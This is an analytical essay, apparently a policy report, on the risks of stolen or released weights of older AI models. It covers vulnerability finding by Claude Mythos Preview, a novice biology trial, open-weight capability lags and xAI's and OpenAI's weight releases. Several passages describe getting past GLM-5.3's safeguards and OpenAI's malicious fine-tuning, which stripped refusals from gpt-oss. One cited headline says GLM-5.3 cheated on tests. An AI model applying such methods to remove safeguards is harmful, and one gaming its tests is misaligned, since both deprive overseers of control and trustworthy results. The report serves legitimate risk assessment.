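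Toner's argument supports guarding old weights for a while but counts against guarding them forever, since other people will eventually build something equivalent. She favours modest efforts to delay the spread of a capability, and a theft would give that capability to whoever holds the copy early. Defenders have no time to prepare for a theft on the day of release, but three years may be enough if they use them. The model's age therefore matters less than what defenders have done since its release, which is hard to measure. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) sets out a way to begin, by defining resilience to a particular shock and then choosing measures of the capacities behind it.

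Toner also describes how the strategy could fail. Progress might be so fast that the buffer is too short, defenders might find it very hard to change their practices, or new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. The last possibility is another case of the elicitation problem, since preparing for what a model could do at release may not be enough for what people can get it to do later.

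One reply is that defenders will always have the better model. Pilz and colleagues note that the performance effect lets large developers use their lead for defence, for example by finding flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. They add that this works only in some domains, since even a very capable model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Toner partly accepts the reply, as one part of using the buffer.

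### Claude Mythos Preview and the speed of patching

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to create a buffer of this kind by offering its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. It had judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. In May the company said that neither it nor anyone else had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

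The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on two cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. This suggests that models from 2025 were less able to carry out a whole attack without human help, at least with the tools AISI used. Testing those older models on the same ranges every year, with the latest tools, would show how much their hazard grows after release.

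The programme also produced some evidence that better models favour defenders. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. If that comparison is fair, a defender with the new model can remove many flaws that an attacker with the old one would never find. But the two versions of Firefox weren't identical, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

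Finding a software flaw protects people only once someone fixes it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. The company said the number was low because many reports were recent, it had probably missed some patches, and maintainers were overloaded, with some asking it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

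Six months later the backlog was much larger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public list of flaws in open-source software. On 2 November the list held 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had published 7,349 and marked 217 as fixed. Nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes had arrived since early September. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, also questioned the quality of the findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine. The list probably understates fixes, since VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed.

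Organisations that can change their own code seem to have done better. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches so far, with data from 33 organisations. That is about 7% of the vulnerabilities found, though the figure isn't directly comparable with the open-source list, which includes unchecked findings. Partners may also have fixed the worst flaws first, in which case the remaining danger is smaller than the percentage suggests.

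Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities whose discovery VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the figure would also be low if the restricted release had worked, because attackers didn't have Mythos Preview and most of the findings were still secret. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and complains that Anthropic hasn't released the details needed to check its claims. If he is right, attackers with other models could already find many of the same flaws, and keeping Mythos Preview from the public gained defenders less time than it seemed to.

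A patch can also take weeks to reach the people who need it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious flaw that a researcher at Anthropic reported in Linux, which runs many of the world's servers. The four-line fix was in the official stable versions by mid-October, but on 31 October two major distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their versions as vulnerable and were working on patches. A security researcher had counted about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed, and had seen scans that appeared to be looking for them.

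Anthropic has meanwhile widened access. It announced in June that it would add about 150 organisations, and it merged Glasswing into a scheme with three levels of vetted access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Its public models block most cybersecurity work.

Once Mythos Preview is old, the danger of a stolen copy would depend on how many of the flaws it can find are still unrepaired. In well-maintained software, that number should fall as defenders search the same code with the same model or a better one. New code brings new flaws, but programmers who check it with a newer model before release should leave few for the old one to find. The danger lasts longest in equipment that rarely gets updates. Glasswing's first seven months don't suggest that the number of unrepaired flaws falls quickly. Open-weight models have recently taken about four months to catch up in overall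 ability. If other developers catch up in hacking skill as fast, they will have done so while most of the known flaws were still unrepaired.

### Biological defences and the novice trial

Mozilla can send a repaired browser to its users within days. The nearest equivalent in biology is a vaccine, which has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. Protective equipment and disease monitoring also take money and years to build up. So if a model can help someone cause an outbreak, r may stay close to 1 long after the model is retired.

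Some biological defences could change faster because they act on a bottleneck. Pilz and colleagues point out that screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment could stop an attacker even if the necessary knowledge is widely available. Such measures would reduce the hazard of every model at once, including those already stolen. Their effectiveness would depend on coverage, since an attacker would look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

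Much also depends on how large u was at the start. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this question in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

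The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but that gap could plausibly be chance. A larger share of the AI group also completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

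So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the low rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The tasks were also simpler than a real project, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one process. But participants worked alone, only during set hours, and couldn't ask an expert for help.

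The trial bears directly on Anthropic's worry about Claude Opus 4, because participants used that model, among others, with its safety classifiers off, and they roughly match the novices Anthropic had in mind. The result suggests that in 2025 a stolen copy of Opus 4 would have given most novices modest help at best with this kind of laboratory work. The trial doesn't cover skilled attackers or models released since, and a small added chance of success still matters if one success could kill a great many people.

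The study by Hong and colleagues also conflicts somewhat with Toner's assessment that models could already help novices make known pathogens, or soon would. She based this partly on OpenAI's statement that its systems were "on the cusp" of doing so. Hong and colleagues found that high scores on written biology tests didn't carry over to laboratory work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows hand movements that text can't. If Toner was too early, defenders have gained time, and the measures she wanted would still be useful.

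The trial also doesn't settle what an old model could do for a novice today. Many participants seem to have struggled to get good answers. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and the models often gave wrong genetic sequences. Participants who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, so lack of practice may not have been the only problem. Hong and colleagues expect people to get better at using AI, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to models with better tools built around them. Repeating the trial with the same 2025 models, but with current tools and better-trained users, would measure how much the hazard of those weights has changed since their release.

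## When do open-weight models make guarding an old model pointless?

Developers' best argument for relaxing the protection of old weights is that an attacker gains nothing by stealing them once an open-weight model can do everything the old model can. The attacker may even prefer the open model, since downloading it involves no break-in for investigators to trace. Staff who guard the old weights would then protect the public more by working on the newest ones, which have no open equal.

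Guarding an old model is pointless if an open-weight model is equally capable at the tasks that matter and the attackers in question can run it, but both conditions are hard to establish.

### The marginal risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning how much they add to what attackers could already do. NTIA applied the same idea in its 2024 report. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps, which also work for the theft of an old closed model:

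1. Specify the threat. "Misuse" is too vague to test, but "a novice uses a stolen copy of Claude Opus 4 to make a known virus" is specific enough.
2. Work out the existing risk, meaning what the same novice could do without the stolen copy.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as the screening of DNA orders.
4. Gather evidence of the added risk. A trial could give one group of novices the old closed model and another group the best open-weight model.
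5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues left open-weight models out of the second step, existing risk, because they wanted to know how much risk those models add. An assessment of a theft should include the open-weight models already in circulation in that step.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier work on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little research to say how large the marginal risk was. They also found that some disagreements arose because studies had covered different steps under different assumptions. For instance, a study can show that a model is able to explain how to grow a virus without showing how much more it helps than a textbook.

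Results also depend on what a model is compared with. An earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers suggested comparing open models with closed models or with older technology. For a stolen model, the fair comparison is with whatever the attacker could otherwise use, which excludes closed models with working safeguards. The choice of comparison also matters in any law or company rule that exempts a model once others match it.

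As a formula, let H be the expected yearly harm from a stolen model if attackers had no comparable AI, and let q be the chance that an attacker could get equal capability elsewhere. Then

added harm = H × (1 − q).

In the invented example of biological attacks, H had reached 3.6 two years after the leak. The theft would account for all of that if attackers had no alternative (q = 0), but for 1.8 at q = 0.5 and only 0.18 at q = 0.95.

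An average value of q can mislead. Suppose open-weight models could replace the stolen one in nine attacks out of ten, but the tenth would do half of all the harm. With q = 0.9, the formula gives an added harm of 0.1H, when the true figure is 0.5H. The formula can also overstate the added harm, because it treats a slightly weaker model as no substitute. If an attacker can download a model that gives 80% of the help, stealing the old one adds only the remaining 20%.

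### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI calculated the four-month average lag it reported in May 2026 by comparing models day by day. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled test results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations.

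This definition of catching up is generous, because an open model that is probably worse can still meet it. If the open model must score higher, the average lag grows to six months. A developer who wants to stop guarding a model should use the stricter figure, because the decision requires good evidence that the open model is equal.

Even six months may be too short. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. It also notes that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, but this matters less for a superseded model, which was already on the market.

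Other estimates of the overall lag are similar. Epoch AI had put it at three months in October 2025. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model and, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), placed it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that CAISI built, which fits Epoch AI's warning about public tests.

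In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking skill by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

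The upper figure comes from AISI's cyber ranges. One of these, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks, and because a model may stall because of poor planning as well as poor hacking.

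AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them. It warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, and against assuming that open models would soon repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, published in October 2026, gives a slightly longer estimate. It reports that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, performed as well at hacking as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's method differs from AISI's, so the two figures don't show that the gap has widened since July.

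| Source | Published | Capability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | 4 (6 by the stricter test) |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Overall | 3.4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

### From a lag to a date

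According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an open model that trails by four months should be about 5 points behind. But Epoch AI directly measured a gap of 8 points, which is equivalent to about seven months of progress. That longer lag agrees better with the stricter test.

Anthropic's recent models have stayed on sale for 12 to 14 months. Even if open-weight models trail the frontier by seven months, a model that led the field at its release would have an open-weight equal for at least its last five months on sale and for as long as its weights exist after that.

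Scores for individual models from Epoch AI mostly fit this picture. The table pairs five closed models with an open-weight model that scored higher.

| Closed model | Release | Score | Open-weight model | Release | Score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.4 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 144.7 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | None |
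| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 147.2 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 5 |

Open models took longest to pass GPT-5, probably because it led the index when it came out. Opus 4 never led it, since OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 a month earlier, so an open model could pass Opus 4 quickly while still trailing the leaders.

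These comparisons are uncertain. The plausible range is 140.4 to 150.4 for Opus 4 and 142.3 to 153.0 for Qwen3, so Opus 4 may have been the better model. By these scores, Opus 4.1 had an open-weight equal before it went on sale, yet Anthropic sold it for a year. Customers may have valued something that the index measures poorly, and attackers could too.

### Equal overall, unequal at hacking

The index averages many tests, so a high mathematics score can offset a low hacking score, even though skill at mathematics doesn't help an attacker break into a network.

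An open-weight model may match an old closed model overall but still trail it at hacking. By Epoch AI's scores, an open-weight model matched Claude Opus 4 in July 2025. But AISI found that open-weight models of that period trailed closed ones at hacking by six to ten months, so one released in July would have matched the hacking ability of closed models from about September 2024 to January 2025, before Opus 4 existed. Kimi K2 Thinking became the most capable Chinese model in November 2025, yet CAISI found it only modestly better at hacking than DeepSeek V3.1, an earlier Chinese model.

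Better evidence of parity at hacking came in 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released in April, matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks but fell behind even Sonnet 4.5 on "The Last Ones". In June, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on both. Opus 4.5 is newer than Opus 4 and GPT-5 and presumably at least as good at hacking, so GLM-5.2 probably matched those two too. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, the day after Anthropic retired Opus 4. Relaxing the protection of Opus 4 when Qwen3 passed it overall could have been almost eleven months too early.

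Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, shows a similar gap at the frontier. It generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Moonshot's own tests, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. AISI and CAISI jointly tested its hacking with ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), while The Decoder reports an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. GPT-5.5 had scored about 41% and Opus 4.8 about 38% in earlier CAISI tests, so Kimi K3 seems to be worse at hacking than even the models it beat in Moonshot's tests. The comparison with those earlier scores is rough, because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the earlier tests and 24% in the joint ones.

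The gap was widest for the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. Kimi K3 never managed this, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but UK AISI / CAISI report that it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Because attackers can try many times, the average understates what a patient attacker could do with Kimi K3, at least against a small and weakly defended network.

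Such gaps may come from how developers train their models. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, may explain Kimi K3's weak hacking. If that other model refuses most hacking requests, its outputs would contain few examples of hacking.

A developer can also deliberately create a gap between a model's general programming skill and its hacking skill. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data but kept general programming skills. The Business Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports a score of 81% on the company's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the changes. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these figures. If they are right, general programming skill will become a worse guide to how much an open model can help a hacker, though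 the new model still hacks better than its predecessor.

### The missing comparison in biology

Anthropic put Opus 4 under stricter protection out of concern that it could help people make biological and other weapons, so an open-weight model matching it at hacking wouldn't settle whether to relax that protection. There is no comparable estimate of how far open-weight models lag in biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

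General science tests suggest that open models are close. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9% on a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. But written tests were a poor guide to laboratory work in the novice trial by Hong and colleagues, so a new trial comparing an open-weight model with Opus 4 would be much better evidence. If Opus 4 gave novices little help, H is small and the comparison matters less. Without a trial, a developer has to guess q in the domain where a mistake could kill the most people.

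### Open models and Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the hardest recent case because Anthropic withheld it from the public over its hacking skill. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic say that open models with similar abilities now exist. Using simple techniques, they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports their results on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

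Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in portraying an open rival as dangerous. But its result also weakens the case for keeping Mythos Preview secret, and other evidence supports part of that result. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Epoch AI started from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

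Equal results on one test don't show that two models are equally good at hacking overall. If GLM-5.3 trailed the frontier by Epoch AI's six to seven months when it was released in August, it matched the frontier of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attack scenarios in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Someone deciding how well to guard Mythos Preview would want that model's results on the same 13 scenarios.

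The policy writer and AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos Preview had become public in April, because the leak would have sped up a change that was coming anyway. In late October, many serious software flaws came to light within a short time, in what people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it.

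His view fits the formula if q rises over time. Suppose an equally capable open-weight model appears six months after a model's release. A thief who takes the model on release day gains six months of extra capability, while one who takes it five months after release gains only one. If H is 12 a year, the first theft adds 6 and the second adds 1. But bringing harm forward can also make it worse, because defenders have less time for repairs, and Glasswing's slow start suggests that six months could matter a great deal.

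Unlike a secret theft, an open release also gives defenders the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems that stop one such attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, faster than a hospital can. If he is right, harm may rise when an open model matches the old closed one, though guarding the closed model can no longer prevent that harm.

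### Does each release lower the bar for the next?

If each model is compared only with those already available, small increases in capability can add up. Suppose developers may publish, or stop guarding, any model that scores no more than 2 points above the best open-weight model, because tests can't reliably detect a smaller difference. Each published model then becomes the baseline for the next. After six 2-point steps, the best public model has gained 12 points, about ten months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, although nobody judged any single step significant.

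The objection is weaker when the models really are equally capable, because publishing a second one doesn't raise the highest capability publicly available. It also applies less to theft than to release, because a copy that stays with one thief doesn't change what everyone else can download. The thief could still publish it later.

Regulators could prevent this drift by comparing every model with the open-weight models available on a fixed date and limiting the total rise in risk since then. But that baseline would soon be out of date, and developers would have to guard models that anyone could match with newer open ones. A better rule might count only open models that other developers released for their own reasons, and exclude those released on the grounds that they added little risk. Companies could still disagree about which releases to exclude.

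A company can also choose a comparison that is too loose from the start. Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier includes closed models that only vetted customers can use, a company could follow this policy and still give attackers something far better than they had.

### If strong open releases stop

An average lag describes what open-weight developers have done so far, and they may not continue. Moonshot has already begun holding back hacking skill. The Business Times reports that in October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find software flaws. The draft is still open for comment, and its effect on open-weight models is uncertain.

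Developers have commercial reasons to release more open-weight models. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after announcing Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own equipment, which spreads it further than Moonshot could alone. Moonshot can still sell its own service. However, these commercial reasons don't depend on the model being good at hacking.

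If an open-weight model already matches an old model, a halt to new releases wouldn't change that. Opus 4 would still have an open-weight equal at hacking even if Z.ai never released another model. The risk is in relaxing protection on a fixed schedule, which assumes that an equal will have appeared by then.

This may matter more for today's new models. In November 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped build working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. If open-weight developers avoid this kind of capability, GPT-6 Cyber could still have no open-weight equal several years after its release.

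### Who can run a very large model?

An open model is an alternative only for people who can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips at 141 gigabytes per chip. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would halve the number of chips, probably with some loss of quality. Few individuals own such equipment, so a low price per token doesn't mean that everyone can run the model privately.

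Attackers who can't run an open-weight model on their own machines can rent one. Moonshot has released Kimi K3's weights, and its licence lets other businesses host the model, although larger ones need a separate agreement, according to TechInformed. Renting is also cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.5. But a hosting company could notice an attack or cut off the customer, so a rented model is less useful to an attacker than one on their own machines.

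The obstacle also shrinks with time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of the leading models within a year. By the time a model nears the end of its service life, an open model that runs on a home computer may therefore match it, at least in overall scores.

A thief also needs equipment to run a stolen model. If that model is as large as Kimi K3, the equipment costs the same, so the open model's size is no reason to think the theft adds anything. But if the old closed model is much smaller than any open model that matches it, the stolen copy could run on machines that the open one couldn't. Developers of closed models rarely publish their models' sizes, so usually only the developer can check this.

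## Why have companies released older weights, and what did they check first?

Once open-weight models catch up with an old closed model, its developer can publish the weights without giving attackers much that is new. xAI (now SpaceXAI) has published the weights of two earlier Grok language models. OpenAI has published weights too, but its best-known recent release consisted of models built for open release, and it disclosed far more than xAI about how it had tested them.

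### GPT-2 and Grok-1

OpenAI set an early precedent with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. It published only a small version at first because it worried that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, giving OpenAI and outside researchers nine months to look for signs of misuse. OpenAI hadn't announced a successor by then, so this was the delayed release of a current model. The developer of an old flagship has usually seen customers use it for a year or more, but only under the safeguards of its own service.

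xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, roughly four months after it first offered the model, by Futurism's count. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, notes that both the weights and the code came under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them with few conditions. The model has 314 billion weights and probably needs about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a home computer has.

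xAI described the training data only as "a large amount of text data" and hadn't fine-tuned the model for any particular task. The published version was therefore the raw model underneath the chatbot, and it had probably never learned to refuse harmful requests. xAI's *grok-1* page on Hugging Face listed a readme file of 975 bytes, or about 150 words, and no safety report.

Grok-1 is a weak example of a company releasing an old model, because xAI announced its successor, Grok-1.5, only after publishing Grok-1's weights. Musk had often attacked OpenAI for keeping its models closed, which gave him a reason to open one of his own. xAI then kept its next models closed, and in February 2025 Futurism accused Musk of hypocrisy.

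### Grok 2.5 and its licence

Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reports that Musk announced the release of the model's weights in August 2025, calling it "our best model last year". The model card, xAI's *Grok 2*, uses the shorter name and states only that the company trained and used the model in 2024, so it was between eight and 20 months old at release. Grok 3 had replaced it as xAI's flagship in February 2025, about six months before the release.

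The licence, which xAI (2025) last updated on 4 November, permits commercial use by anyone who follows the company's acceptable use policy. In outline, that policy requires people to obey the law, avoid harming people or property, and respect guardrails. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* described the original terms in the same way, reporting that businesses could use the model if they followed xAI's guidelines. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* called the licence non-commercial, which was probably a mistake.

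The agreement's tightest restriction bars anyone from using the weights, modified versions or outputs to train or improve another general-purpose AI model, although users may fine-tune Grok 2 itself. Under a later clause, the agreement places no restrictions on the use of outputs. The two clauses conflict, and a court might have to decide which prevails. xAI was evidently willing to let others run its old model but wanted to stop rivals from distilling it. An AI engineer quoted in Deccan Chronicle called some of the terms "anti-competitive".

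The licence does much less to prevent misuse. xAI can revoke it, and a user who breaks the terms must stop using the model and delete every copy, but a criminal who has downloaded the weights can ignore both requirements. The terms might deter a hosting company, which has a reputation and assets to lose. The licence also makes users, rather than xAI, responsible for adding suitable filters and human oversight.

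xAI published no safety tests with the model. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* (2026) found only usage information in the model card, and no paper or description of the training data. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* points out that earlier versions of Grok had produced hateful and conspiratorial text, which xAI had to fix. The company may have tested Grok 2.5 privately, but outsiders can't tell whether it checked what fine-tuning would do.

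The marginal risk from xAI's release was probably small, because stronger open-weight models were already available. Beebom named the Chinese models Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 as the leading ones at the time. xAI could have supported its decision by publishing a comparison of its model with those four in biology and hacking.

Musk presented the release as a step towards openness, according to Outlook Business. Malik (2025), in *Elon Musk Open-Sources Old Grok AI Model To Woo Developers*, interpreted it as an attempt to win over developers and users. If so, the gain looks modest. Hugging Face counted 7,813 downloads of the model in one month, and none of the hosting companies that work with the site offered it. The model's files take up about 500 gigabytes, and running it requires eight graphics chips, a lot of equipment for a model that newer ones had surpassed.

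### The promised release of Grok 3

In the August announcement, Musk also promised to open Grok 3 "in about 6 months". In February 2026, a year after Grok 3 launched, someone asked him on X whether xAI would release it, and he answered "Yes". He had only repeated his promise, although TechBriefly wrote that he had fulfilled it.

Grok 3's weights don't seem to have been released. It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source*, written after mid-July, reports that the six months had passed without a release. LLM Reference's *Grok 3*, a catalogue entry recent enough to recommend the much later Grok 4.7, lists the weights as "Not released". Such catalogues can be out of date, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that the release was more than six months late.

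xAI's notice, *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, gives the date Grok 3 left the company's API but doesn't mention the weights. Grok 3 has earned nothing there since, so lost sales of the model can't easily explain the delay in releasing its weights. xAI may want to protect design features that Grok 3 shares with its successors, or may have other priorities. A company loses less by publishing a model's weights once the model's value has fallen, but it still needs a reason to do the work.

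SpaceXAI published the code of Grok Build, its programming tool, in July 2026. The code runs on the user's computer and contains no Grok weights, so this was not a model release. According to Willison's *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, SpaceXAI released the code just after users discovered that the tool could upload entire folders to the company's storage. One user had seen it send passwords and private documents.

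### OpenAI's gpt-oss models were new

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. It trained them to be open-weight models, and they had never been its main product, though people sometimes describe them as old flagships that the company gave away. Their release in the same month as Grok 2.5 may have added to the confusion.

| Model | Age when the weights came out | Already superseded? | Licence | Safety tests published |
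|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | About 4 months | No | Apache 2.0 | None on the model's page |
| Grok 2.5 | 8 to 20 months | Yes, for about 6 months | xAI's own | None on the model's page |
| Grok 3 | Apparently unreleased | Yes | None yet | None with a release |
| gpt-oss | New | No | Apache 2.0 | Detailed tests under malicious fine-tuning |

OpenAI knew it would publish the weights, so it could take precautions before training. It filtered hazardous biological material out of the data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The developer of an old flagship model can't do this without training a new one.

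Halving the biology data used to train gpt-oss had no visible effect on its biology scores, though leaving the data out entirely might have. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full biology datasets. The two models scored about the same on biology after OpenAI removed their refusals.

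### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

Earlier developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this missed the main danger, because a determined attacker would modify the model first. They therefore modified a model as such an attacker might, a method they call malicious fine-tuning, and measured the result.

Their imagined attacker has skilled staff, can collect specialist data and spends millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. The team used OpenAI's own methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. They worked on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in three ways:

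1. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little or no loss of ability on a general science test.
2. For biology, they trained it to search the web while it worked, and gave it specialist questions. They also had another model, o3, insert mistakes into laboratory instructions for gpt-oss to find, since early trials had shown this to be its weakest area.
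3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges in which it had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

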